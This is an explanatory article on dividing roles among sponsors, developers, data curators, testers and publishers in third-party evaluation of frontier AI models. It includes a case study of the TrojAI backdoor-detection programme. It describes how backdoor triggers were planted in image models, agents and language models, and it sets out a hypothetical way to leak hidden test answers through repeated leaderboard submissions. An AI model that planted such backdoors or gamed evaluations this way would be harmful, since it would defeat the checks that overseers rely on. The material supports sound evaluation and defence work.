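# Separating Evaluator Roles in Third-Party Evaluation of Frontier AI Models

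## The jobs in an evaluation and the conflicts between them

A third-party evaluation of a frontier AI model is a test by an organisation other than the developer, the company that trained the model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of the day; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network or find the fault in a failed virology experiment. Others test for bad behaviour such as lying, or for ways to get past the safeguards that should stop the model from helping criminals. Developers run such tests themselves to help them decide whether to release a model and with what restrictions. They also bring in outsiders, partly for expertise and partly because a company that grades its own product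 has a reason to grade it generously.

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen third-party evaluators worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. They include nonprofits such as SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), along with government institutes and consulting firms. Each evaluation consists of several jobs, which these organisations and the developers divide in very different ways.

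### From commission to report

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a forthcoming model could coach someone with little training through laboratory work on a dangerous virus. If the ministry commissions and pays for a test, it is the sponsor. The European Commission has a similar arrangement. It chose a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI, and including SecureBio, to help it monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. In other cases, the developer pays. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, does other assessments without payment, and discloses whether it was paid.

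The performer is the party whose product is under test. The term comes from US research agencies, which use it for a team they fund and then test, as in TrojAI, an intelligence-community programme on detecting hidden tampering in AI models. In frontier evaluation, the performer is the developer. The term fits imperfectly because an agency can use its funding to hold a performer to the terms of the test, but a frontier developer usually doesn't need the sponsor's money.

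The developer has to protect a set of files containing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Developers of closed-weight models therefore keep the weights to themselves and let customers send in questions and receive answers.

The data curator writes, checks and guards the test items. In the ministry's case, these might be two hundred questions about laboratory troubleshooting, each with an answer key or a rubric (a list of criteria for grading a free-form answer). The curator may also put the questions to human specialists so that their scores can be compared with a model's. Guarding the items matters because a model trained on them can score well by recall. With sequestered data, the performer sends its software to be run on the items and never sees them. A held-out set is a part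 of the items that the curator keeps back even from people who may see the rest. If a model does much better on the shared items than on the held-out ones, the shared items have probably leaked or someone has tuned the model to them.

The metric-setting evaluator decides what to measure, how to score it and what result counts as a pass. For the ministry, it might rule that the model fails if it outscores the median virologist over ten attempts at each question. Because the test measures dangerous knowledge, the developer hopes for a low score. Preregistration is one guard against changing these decisions later. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute's staff write down and approve the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they start work on the model.

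The test partner runs the test. It hosts the infrastructure, executes the runs and keeps the environment contained, which matters once a model has tools that could reach the outside world. What it can find out depends on its access:

- Black-box access gives it the model's outputs only.
- Grey-box access adds some internals, or versions of the model without safeguards.
- White-box access extends to the weights and the model's internal states.

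Black-box access would be poorly suited to the ministry's question, because a model with its safeguards on may refuse half the items, and a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology queries and also supplied a "railfree" variant, a version without learned refusals. On a task that asked the model to design genetic sequences that evade DNA suppliers' screening tools, the version meant for launch refused outright, while the railfree variant set a new high score.

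The test partner also needs a harness, the software around the model in a test, which sets its prompts, tools, memory, retries and budget. The same model can fail a task with one attempt and no tools but succeed with ten attempts and a search engine. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, warns that too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, while too much tuning on the test items inflates the score. Developers' advice on elicitation is useful because they know their own models best. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the most out of GPT-5.6 Sol but chose the methods itself.

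If the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, the test partner has to send every question there, and the developer could keep a copy. The AI Security Institute therefore lists non-logging guarantees, which are promises not to record the queries, as one way to protect its tests.

The last role is the publisher, who writes the report and decides what it contains and when it appears. Some material has to be left out, because a report on dangerous biology could give readers dangerous knowledge. The usual worry is that the report will also omit things it should include. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance so that they can mark confidential business information, but gives them no authority to remove unfavourable findings. For reports that developers publish themselves, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for disclosing what a chemical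 or biological test measured, how it was run and how the result affected decisions. An agreement between the data company Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute gave the developer more control. The government would create benchmarks, Scale would run the tests, and the developer would choose whether to share the results with the institute.

### Two jobs in one hand

The six jobs can be paired in fifteen ways, and a party that holds both jobs in any pair can damage the result, deliberately or by accident.

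| Jobs held by one party | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Performer and data curator | The developer can train its model on the items, or train it to fail exactly those items. |
| Performer and metric-setting evaluator | It can set the pass mark where its model already stands. |
| Performer and test partner | It can elicit half-heartedly, or rerun the test until a result suits it. |
| Performer and sponsor | It can hire a lenient evaluator and drop a strict one. |
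| Performer and publisher | It can bury a bad result or quote only the flattering part. |
| Sponsor and data curator | It can choose topics that yield the answer it wants. |
| Sponsor and metric-setting evaluator | It can move the pass mark to justify a decision it has already made. |
| Sponsor and test partner | It can save money on runs and elicitation with nobody to object. |
| Sponsor and publisher | It can sit on a finding that embarrasses it. |
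| Data curator and metric-setting evaluator | One blind spot shapes both the questions and the scoring. |
| Data curator and test partner | Staff who know the answers can fit the harness to them, even without meaning to. |
| Data curator and publisher | The author of a test has a reason to oversell what it measures. |
| Test partner and metric-setting evaluator | Staff who see early scores can change the scoring rule to rescue a failed run. |
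| Test partner and publisher | It can leave out its own crashed runs and containment failures. |
| Metric-setting evaluator and publisher | It can pick the headline measure after seeing which one looks most striking. |

The worst pairs of jobs to combine are those that include the performer, because the party with the opportunity to cheat also has a strong motive. How it would cheat depends on the test. A company that wants a high leaderboard rank would train its model to answer the test items. On a test of dangerous knowledge, it would gain by training the model to fail or refuse the items, but the knowledge would remain in the weights and anyone could get it by rewording the question. With the other pairs, the more likely harm is an honest mistake that no second party is there to catch, although a sponsor can have motives of its own.

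Few evaluations keep all six jobs separate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio used its own benchmarks, chose the methods, ran the tests and published the report, so the main separation was between SecureBio and OpenAI. The US standards agency NIST (2026) separates more of the jobs in a programme it opened in July 2026. Data providers submit a private dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST acts as a neutral host that runs the tests and publishes the scores. The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and developers take part voluntarily.

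Even when an outsider does all the testing, the developer often still sets the pass mark. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a process in which a company's internal teams assess whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum describes three ways outsiders can contribute. They can check the developer's own tests and reasoning (confirmation), test the safety claims with their own methods (robustness), or provide expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal assessment (supplementation). All three are called third-party assessment, but an outsider engaged for supplementation may contribute only labour to a test that the developer commissions, scores and reports.

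### Separation and independence

Separation of roles means that different parties hold the jobs in an evaluation, which limits how much any one party can influence the result. It differs from independence, which means that a party has no stake in the result and therefore less reason to influence it.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Accenture is a separate company, but it does not seem fully independent of Anthropic. It also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools by large firms, as NPR reported, and the press releases did not address the potential conflict. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation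 organisations, defines independence as requiring at least no ownership or governance by a frontier company, no other significant commercial business with one, and no reward that depends on the findings. Accenture's other business with Anthropic would seem to fail the second condition if it counts as significant.

An evaluator's stake in a company can be much less visible than a contract. METR takes no ordinary payment from AI companies, but it discloses, in a statement quoted by NPR, that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with them because they give it access to unreleased models and to computing power it does not fully pay for. It shares a building with some of their staff, and some of its people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the Forum's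 standard for independent evaluations, misses recent employment and pending job offers and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He is a hostile critic, but METR's disclosure supports him on future access, and an evaluator that also wants to test the next model can hardly avoid that stake.

The reverse case is an evaluator that has no stake in the result but does every job itself. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government and counts the absence of conflicts of interest among the strengths of outside evaluators. But it designs the tests, builds the harnesses, runs the models, grades the answers and writes the reports. If its experts get an answer key wrong, the error can go straight into the result, even without any bias from the developer. The institute guards against such errors with internal review before testing and some help from outside advisers.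 This is a weaker check than a separate party with its own copy of the items.

### Who controls the model

A crash-test laboratory can buy a car from a dealer, and an evaluator can similarly subscribe to a released model. But by then the model is already in use, and its safeguards limit what the evaluator can learn about its capabilities. Testing earlier or in more depth requires the developer's consent. The developer, which has the strongest interest in the result, therefore also controls the access that everyone else needs to evaluate the model.

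Brundage and colleagues call the developer's position a structural conflict of interest because the company competes on speed and market share while judging whether its own system is too risky to release. The developer usually grants deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Developers do have an interest in honest results, though it competes with their launch schedules. They have fixed problems that government testers found before release, and a credible report helps them sell to cautious customers.

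Launch dates often take priority over the time an evaluation needs. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to test the Astra model before its release, although under the AEF-1 standard an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately had four days to test.

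## A research programme that kept testers and tested apart: TrojAI

The testers in TrojAI, a US government research programme, had far more control than SecureBio had over its four days with Astra. They made the test data themselves, ran every test on their own machines and decided how often a team could try again. The programme's sponsor, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. The fullest account is the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

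A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that reads road signs. An attacker adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign". The model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so normal testing doesn't reveal the trojan, but a yellow square can make the model misread a stop sign.

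TrojAI was designed for the case where a buyer receives a finished model and cannot check how the supplier trained it. IARPA paid research teams to write detectors, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. The programme tested these detectors using AI models as test data, much as a trial of a diagnostic kit uses blood samples.

### Who held which job

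The performers were the teams that wrote the detectors. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists four main contractors: ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. University groups at Purdue, UC San Diego, Boston University and elsewhere worked with them. Teams without an IARPA contract could also submit detectors, but Reese and colleagues write that outside participation was lower than they had hoped.

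Four other organisations did the testing: NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and Sandia National Laboratories. NIST had the most visible role because it ran the test server and the public leaderboard. APL's Chace Ashcraft co-wrote the paper behind one type of trigger in the reinforcement-learning rounds, where the models were agents that learn by trial and error. One such agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. If it saw five lava squares in the shape of a cross, the backdoor made it walk into the lava. SEI worked on planting backdoors by editing a language model's weights directly. Staff from NIST, APL and SEI also ran their own experiments on the detectors that teams submitted. Seven Sandia staff co-wrote the final report, but it does not list Sandia among the groups behind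 those experiments.

TrojAI kept the performers away from three of the jobs in an evaluation but did little to separate those jobs from one another, because the testing side held all three. The testing side was the data curator, because it trained and guarded the test models, and the test partner, because it ran the detectors. It also computed the scores and published the pass mark, which made it at least part of the metric-setting evaluator. Reese and colleagues attribute a later change of metric to "the program", so IARPA may have had a say in that decision.

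The final report separates testers and performers less strictly than the tests did. Performers wrote the technical chapters on their own methods, while the testers wrote the chapters on how they ran the tests and what they learned from the results. The testers' chapters deserve more weight on how well a detector worked.

### From upload to leaderboard

NIST's *Submission* page and the final report together show what happened to a detector after a team had finished writing it.

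1. The team packed the detector into a Singularity container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST supplied a template. Each team had to name a contact person at its institution when it registered.
2. The team uploaded the file to Google Drive and shared it with a NIST account. NIST's security policy forbade incoming connections, so its server checked the account for new files about every ten minutes.
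3. The team could first ask for a smoke test, a quick run on public data to see whether the program worked at all. In the first round this used just two models from the public training set, according to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the page that documents the round's data.
4. For the real test, the server put the container in a queue and then copied it into a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the rest of the hardware. The virtual machine had no network connection. It did have a read-only copy of the sequestered models.
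5. The server called the detector once for each model. Each time, the detector returned one number, its estimate of the probability that the model had a backdoor. If it ran out of time, NIST filled in 0.5 for the missing answers.
6. NIST compared the answers with the truth and computed the scores.
7. NIST posted the scores on the leaderboard and shared the log of the run with that team only. It suppressed all messages from the detector itself, because a detector could have used them to smuggle out details of the sequestered models.
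8. The team waited for its next turn. It could submit roughly every twelve hours, depending on the queue, and the leaderboard displayed the time remaining.

The isolation protected NIST as well as the data, because NIST ran outsiders' containers on government machines without vetting them. The virtual machines stopped the code in those containers from reaching the rest of the system, and NIST could call the contact person if a container did something odd.

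NIST withheld the models from the teams because IARPA wanted detectors that work without a human expert, and a team that had the models could inspect them by hand. Sending out the models and asking for answers would have been much simpler. Sequestration also kept authors from restarting their code or fixing a setting, which research code often needs. A team whose container failed to start had to correct it, upload it again and wait for the server to detect the new version.

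### What the scores mean

The first rounds used cross-entropy loss, a measure on which lower is better. For each model, the loss is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the detector's estimated probability of a backdoor, and *y* is 1 if the model really has one and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, the loss depends on how much probability the detector gave to the right answer. A detector that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11 on that model. One that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. NIST averaged the losses over all the test models.

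A detector that outputs a probability of 0.5 for every model scores 0.693, and the pass mark in Round 1 was half of that, 0.3465. A detector that gave the right answer a probability of about 71% on every model would barely pass.

Early detectors were often right about which models had backdoors but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and under this metric a few confident mistakes could ruin a detector's average score. The teams spent considerable time adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip them so that none came too close to 0 or 1. Clipping improved their scores but didn't make the detectors better at finding backdoors.

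The programme later made ROC-AUC its main metric for detection. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Clipping can't raise ROC-AUC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But a buyer can't tell from a good ROC-AUC what score should be high enough to reject a particular model.

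In some rounds near the end, the performers had to repair models instead of detecting backdoors. The leaderboard scored these repairs by fidelity, which is the fraction of the backdoor's success rate that the repair removed multiplied by the fraction of the model's ordinary accuracy that remained. If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second factor prevents a repair from scoring well if it removes the backdoor but also destroys most of the model's accuracy.

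### Training, test and holdout sets

Over the whole programme, the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from simple networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set, with the right answers, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the test set on NIST's server and used it for the leaderboard. They also kept back a holdout set, which they used much less often.

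| Round | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification, June 2020 (Round 1) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Image classification, February 2021 (Round 4) | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| Sentiment classification, April 2021 | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | none |
| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | none |

The testers shrank the training sets because they wanted detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from very few examples. With a thousand examples, a team can instead tune its detector to one kind of model.

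The holdout set was necessary because each score reveals some information about the test set, even if nobody outside sees the items. Suppose a team submits twenty versions of its detector and keeps each change that improves the score. Some of those changes make the detector better in general, but others only suit the hundred models on the server, and the team can't tell which are which. Reese and colleagues compare the process to a manual form of gradient ascent, a method computers use to optimise something step by step.

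A dishonest team could go faster by submitting a program that answers 0.5 for every model except one, which it recognises by a numerical fingerprint of the weights and gives 0.9. On a hundred-model test set, the average loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.687 if that model had a backdoor and rise to 0.709 if it did not. The team would learn one secret answer from a single public number and could put that answer in the next version of its program. NIST also gave each team a table of its right and wrong classifications at every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which reveals more than the average loss. There is no sign that any team cheated in this way.

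Rate limits slow the leak, but TrojAI's limit was fairly loose. One submission every twelve hours would add up to about 700 in a year. A separate trojan-detection contest allows each team five submissions a day on a validation set but only five in total on the test set, according to its *FAQ*. TrojAI offered a "dev" option with fewer software checks, but it ran on the same models as the official test. Teams were therefore practising on the set that determined their results, and the holdout set was the main protection against overfitting to it.

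### The first holdout result

When detectors had met the pass mark in Round 1, NIST ran them on the holdout set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the results for five containers from four teams:

| Team | Cross-entropy loss | 95% margin | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IceTorch | 0.225 | ±0.098 | 0.971 |
| IceTorch | 0.233 | ±0.083 | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | ±0.117 | 0.920 |
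| trojaicy | 0.399 | ±0.123 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | ±0.127 | 0.895 |

All five had beaten 0.3465 on the test set, but two missed it on the holdout set. NIST pointed out that several teams had still passed and concluded that "we collectively haven't over-fit the test dataset".

That conclusion was somewhat generous. Only two of the four teams passed on the holdout set, and only IceTorch beat the pass mark by more than the margin of error. But the two failures don't prove that repeated submissions had leaked anything. NIST chose these containers because they had scored well on the test set, and some had probably been lucky. Those would tend to do worse on fresh data even if they had been submitted only once. The holdout set's hundred models were too few to distinguish bad luck from modest overfitting.

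### Overfitting in later rounds

For a more thorough check, the testers ran the submitted detectors on all three sets of Round 4 image models (training, test and holdout) and plotted several teams' scores over time. A detector tuned to the training models would score much higher on those than on the other two sets. If a team had extracted information from the test set through repeated submissions, its detector would score much higher on the test set than on the holdout set.

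The testers found overfitting to the training set but not to the test set. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, for example, made a poor first submission, then three that did very well on the training set and badly on the test and holdout sets. Its fifth did worse on the training set but better on the other two, and it passed the round. For the teams the testers examined, test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores. This is decent evidence that the limits on feedback worked, at least for a few teams in one round with 288 models in each hidden set.

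The testers also looked for over-specialisation, where a detector works on the round it was built for but fails on others. They took the detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4, all on image classification, and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. ARM-UCSD's detectors did well on Round 3 but poorly on Rounds 2 and 4. TrinitySRITrojAI's Round 4 detectors did well on their own round but generalised badly to the earlier ones. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's detectors generalised better with each round. Reese and colleagues rightly count that as a success for the programme, but most of it comes from one team.

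When Round 4 opened, NIST automatically used the new test set to evaluate every container that teams were still sharing, as TrojAI's *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) announced. This tested the old detectors on triggers that the teams had not prepared for, including several triggers in one model and triggers that worked only under certain conditions.

Even so, a hidden test set covers only a small part of the models a detector might have to check. For Round 4, the testers estimated that the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, of which they had analysed around 300. NIST's *Results* page warns that a leaderboard score describes performance on one dataset and does not indicate a detector's general quality.

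In their chapter on lessons learned, Reese and colleagues still name overfitting as a constant challenge. Detectors overfitted to the training data or to the peculiarities of a round, and they were very sensitive to factors such as how long the inspected model had been trained. Combining several detectors improved test scores, but the gains did not always hold on the holdout data. Reese and colleagues call sequestered testing crucial because it let them try triggers and model types that the performers had never seen. This is their judgement after building the system and using it for years, but they did not measure how much worse a take-home test would have been.

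### Mistakes on the testing side

Keeping the performers away from the data does not prevent errors by the people who make the data. In Round 1, a software bug left some models without any trigger although they were labelled "poisoned". NIST disclosed the error and told teams not to use the models, but two of them were among the 100 in the test set. A good detector would have correctly given each a low probability of having a backdoor. If it gave 1%, for example, it would have received a penalty of 4.6 points on each model, which adds 0.09 to its average penalty, more than a quarter of the pass mark. The bug did not affect the holdout set.

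A subtler problem arose with language models. The testers planted trigger phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", by training a model on them many times. The model then tended to complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury", which made the backdoor very easy to find. A detector could rely on this side effect and still be unable to find a more carefully planted backdoor. The testers noticed this and changed their method for later models.

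They saw this most clearly in the April 2024 round, which had twelve training models, twelve test models and no holdout set. The best detectors from four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the test models. The testers then tried the same detectors on twelve other models, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise figures, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance alone. The test set was not representative, even though it had been kept secret.

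Detectors also flagged some clean models that had learned accidental shortcuts from their training data, because such shortcuts behave much like a backdoor. These were false alarms by the testers' labels, but an attacker might be able to exploit the same weakness. Whether such a detection should count as an error depends on what the buyer wants to know. In TrojAI, the group that made and labelled the models also scored the answers, so a performer who disagreed with a label had no separate party to appeal to.

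A second team with its own copy of the models could have checked their labels and tried simple detectors on them before a round opened. TrojAI did at least publish data afterwards. When Round 1 ended, NIST announced that it would release the test and holdout models, which allowed anyone to look for mistakes. NIST could release them because Round 2 used different models.

### Face-recognition software

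TrojAI borrowed from an older practice at NIST. Since the 2000s, the agency has tested commercial face-recognition software on photographs that the vendors never see, such as visa and police photos. Each vendor sends NIST its compiled software, which NIST can run but cannot easily read. NIST runs the software on its own computers and publishes the error rates under the vendor's name.

A good result helps these vendors sell their products, so sequestered testing can work with commercial vendors as well as with contractors whom the sponsor pays. It requires the vendor to hand over a working copy of its product.

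### Why the design does not transfer directly to frontier models

In TrojAI, the testers owned the models, which were valuable and secret. They had trained the models, held the weights, and knew which ones had backdoors because they had inserted them. The performers submitted detectors, which were programs they could easily copy. IARPA had contracts with the main performer teams, and the other teams had volunteered.

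In a frontier evaluation, the secret model is the product under test, and it belongs to the developer, which has a commercial interest in the result. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the test items have to go there, so they are no longer sequestered as TrojAI's were. This kind of leakage is already a problem for frontier benchmarks. If the weights go to the tester instead, the tester must hold them in a secure environment, which is much harder than isolating a detector for a few hours.

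Testers of frontier models also could not simply build their own to practise on. Training even TrojAI's small language models from scratch cost too much, so its testers modified existing ones. TrojAI's testers could mark each detector right or wrong because they knew what was in every model. Frontier testers would have no such answers to mark against, because nobody knows in advance what a new frontier model can do.

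The incentives also differ. Every TrojAI team wanted its detector to find as many backdoors as possible, so NIST could assume that a low score reflected a weak detector or a software fault. A frontier developer hopes its model will score low on a test of dangerous capabilities, and hiding the questions does not ensure that the model performs as well as it can.

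## Deciding who may hold which role for a frontier model

The developer is the performer in a frontier evaluation, so whoever sets up the evaluation has to assign the other five roles and decide whether the developer may also hold any of them. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, proposes first identifying which organisations are capable of the work, then choosing the most suitable of them. The memo concerns only the development of evaluations, which covers the data curator's role and part of the metric-setting evaluator's, but the same two steps also work for choosing who runs a test and who publishes the result.

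### Six kinds of organisation

Thurnherr and colleagues say that letting developers write evaluations makes use of their expertise and keeps costs low, but creates a conflict of interest and weakens outside oversight. They make an exception for urgent cases, where a serious harm could come soon and no established test exists. The organisation that can write a test fastest should then do so, and that may well be the developer.

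Developers want to keep the central role. The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it, and leaves developers to choose when and how deeply outsiders take part. The Forum points out that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. That is a fair objection to handing all evaluation to outsiders at once, but the Forum has an interest in the matter because it represents the companies being tested.

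Its report also contains a good argument for outside testing. Outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find errors in the original code, biases in the scoring, or results that change with small changes in the prompt. The Forum suggests rerunning tests where a model came out just below a danger threshold, where a small error helps the developer most.

A government institute can work with classified information and doesn't depend on developers for business. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study of nine auditing regimes in other industries, in which public bodies, or private bodies they appointed, tended to do more of the testing and judging when risks were high and information was sensitive. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against overstating the need for security clearances, because much of the work on biological risk, such as testing whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory methods,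 doesn't require them.

The main drawback is cost. Scale argues that without commercial testers, governments would have to build expensive testing infrastructure and still could not keep up with demand. Scale has an interest in this argument because it sells commercial testing, but the cost is real. A government institute also tests for the risks its government cares about. The UK's AI Security Institute currently prioritizes chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomous systems, and effects on society, so a sponsor concerned about other risks may need a different evaluator.

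Non-profit evaluators can avoid taking the developer's money. METR, for instance, is funded by donations, but this does not guarantee it good terms with developers. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns against thinking that METR "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early pilots. Non-disclosure agreements covered all the work, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. A developer can gain credibility from a respected non-profit's name even when the non-profit could not have published a bad result.

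A commercial testing firm can hire quickly and run many tests at once, so it is well suited to being a test partner. But it needs repeat business, which Thurnherr and colleagues warn could push an evaluator towards favourable findings. Ownership can be a problem too. In June 2025, a few months after Scale announced its agreement to test models for the US government, Meta bought a 49% stake in the company and hired its chief executive.

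Universities have many of the subject experts who can write good test items. These experts often don't need early access to a model, since they can write many tests to work on any model. Thurnherr and colleagues expect grants to outside groups to encourage experiments and replication but weaken quality control. Academic groups are less well placed to run a large test before release, because few have the secure infrastructure for it.

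The last candidate is a rival developer, which has the staff and computing power and doesn't need the tested company's money. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests could run.

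Anthropic and OpenAI each published something favourable about the other. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

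However, all of these models had already been released. Before a release, a developer has a commercial reason to keep a new model away from competitors. Rivals might also test each other's models less strictly if each expects the other to test its next one. One friendly exchange can't show how they would behave if a bad result could delay a launch.

A reasonable starting allocation would be:

| Organisation | Best suited to | Main reason for caution |
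| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Performer, with advice on elicitation | It gains from the result |
| Government institute | Sponsor, metric-setting evaluator, tests with classified material | Cost, and its government's own priorities |
| Non-profit evaluator | Metric-setting evaluator, publisher | It needs the developer's goodwill for access |
| Commercial testing firm | Test partner | Repeat business, other contracts and owners |
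| Academic group | Data curator | Little secure infrastructure |
| Rival developer | Repeating tests on released models | Competition, or mutual leniency |

### Rules on combining roles

A suitable organisation can become unsuitable because of other work it does for the developer. An auditor that helped to build a safeguard or a test, for example, would be checking its own work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed risk models, which estimate how an AI system could cause harm and how likely that harm is. One conclusion was that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them.

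The rule's proper scope is not quite clear. The paper's heading applies it to supporting and auditing "the same model", while the text beneath covers services to model developers in general. On the narrow reading, a firm could help with one model's safeguards and audit the next model a few months later. The next model may well have the same safeguards, so the broad reading is safer, but it would exclude more firms from a field with only a few dozen evaluators.

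Either reading would affect what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, where outsiders give a developer extra staff or expertise for its own assessment. A firm that did this for a model could not later confirm the results. The workshop rule is expert opinion, and Jackson and colleagues offer no evidence on how much damage combining roles does.

Brundage and colleagues propose more detailed rules, adapted largely from financial auditing:

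- **Equity.** A lead auditor should own no shares directly in the audited company and should disclose indirect interests, such as a fund that holds the shares. Other members of the team may own shares but must disclose them.
- **Cooling-off periods.** People should wait before moving from a developer to its auditor, or in the other direction.
- **Non-audit services.** An audit firm should keep audits strictly apart from consulting and other services.
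- **Revenue.** An audit firm should not depend on any single client for a material share of its income, meaning a share large enough that people could reasonably doubt its independence.

The equity rule is a compromise because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the developers, and a complete ban could leave too few people to do the audits. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

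Brundage and colleagues don't say how long a cooling-off period should last. If a long one would exclude too many people, they would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. They admit that a lead auditor could then be in charge in name only while a subcontractor does the real work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

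The revenue rule is the hardest to apply. Other professions often set the limit for one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If a firm's only clients are five frontier developers that pay equal fees, each provides 20% of its income. The firm would need at least seven such clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%, and there may not be that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could take on other work. Work for other clients would lower each developer's share of the firm's income, but selling other work to the developers it audits would create the conflict that the rule on non-audit services should prevent.

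Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations that such rules would affect, including METR and Apollo Research. Their knowledge of the field makes the proposals more practical, but the exceptions deserve some scrutiny.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets conditions for a particular evaluation. Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues wrote the first version in 2025 under the title *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. SecureBio, which helped to develop the standard, groups its conditions under five headings. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and Brundage and colleagues describe what several of them require:

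1. **Sufficient access and resources.** The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model and ideally has access to its internals. It has enough time to be thorough and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
2. **Minimal conflicts of interest.** Payment does not depend on the results, and the evaluator discloses potential conflicts, including financial dependence.
3. **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. It also chooses the metrics and what counts as success or failure.
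4. **Transparent methods and results.** The report identifies the evaluator and describes the scope, the limits on access and any constraints on publication.
5. **Protection of sensitive information.** The evaluator may withhold dangerous or proprietary details. SecureBio applies this by stating whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions.

These conditions mainly protect an evaluator from the developer and do much less to separate the jobs on the evaluator's side. SecureBio follows the standard for every assessment, yet it held most of those jobs itself for GPT-5.6 Sol. The third condition even encourages this, because an evaluator that controls the methods and the presentation is both metric-setting evaluator and publisher. AEF-1 is therefore a sensible minimum for a sponsor to require of each outside organisation, but the sponsor still has to decide how to divide the work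 among them.

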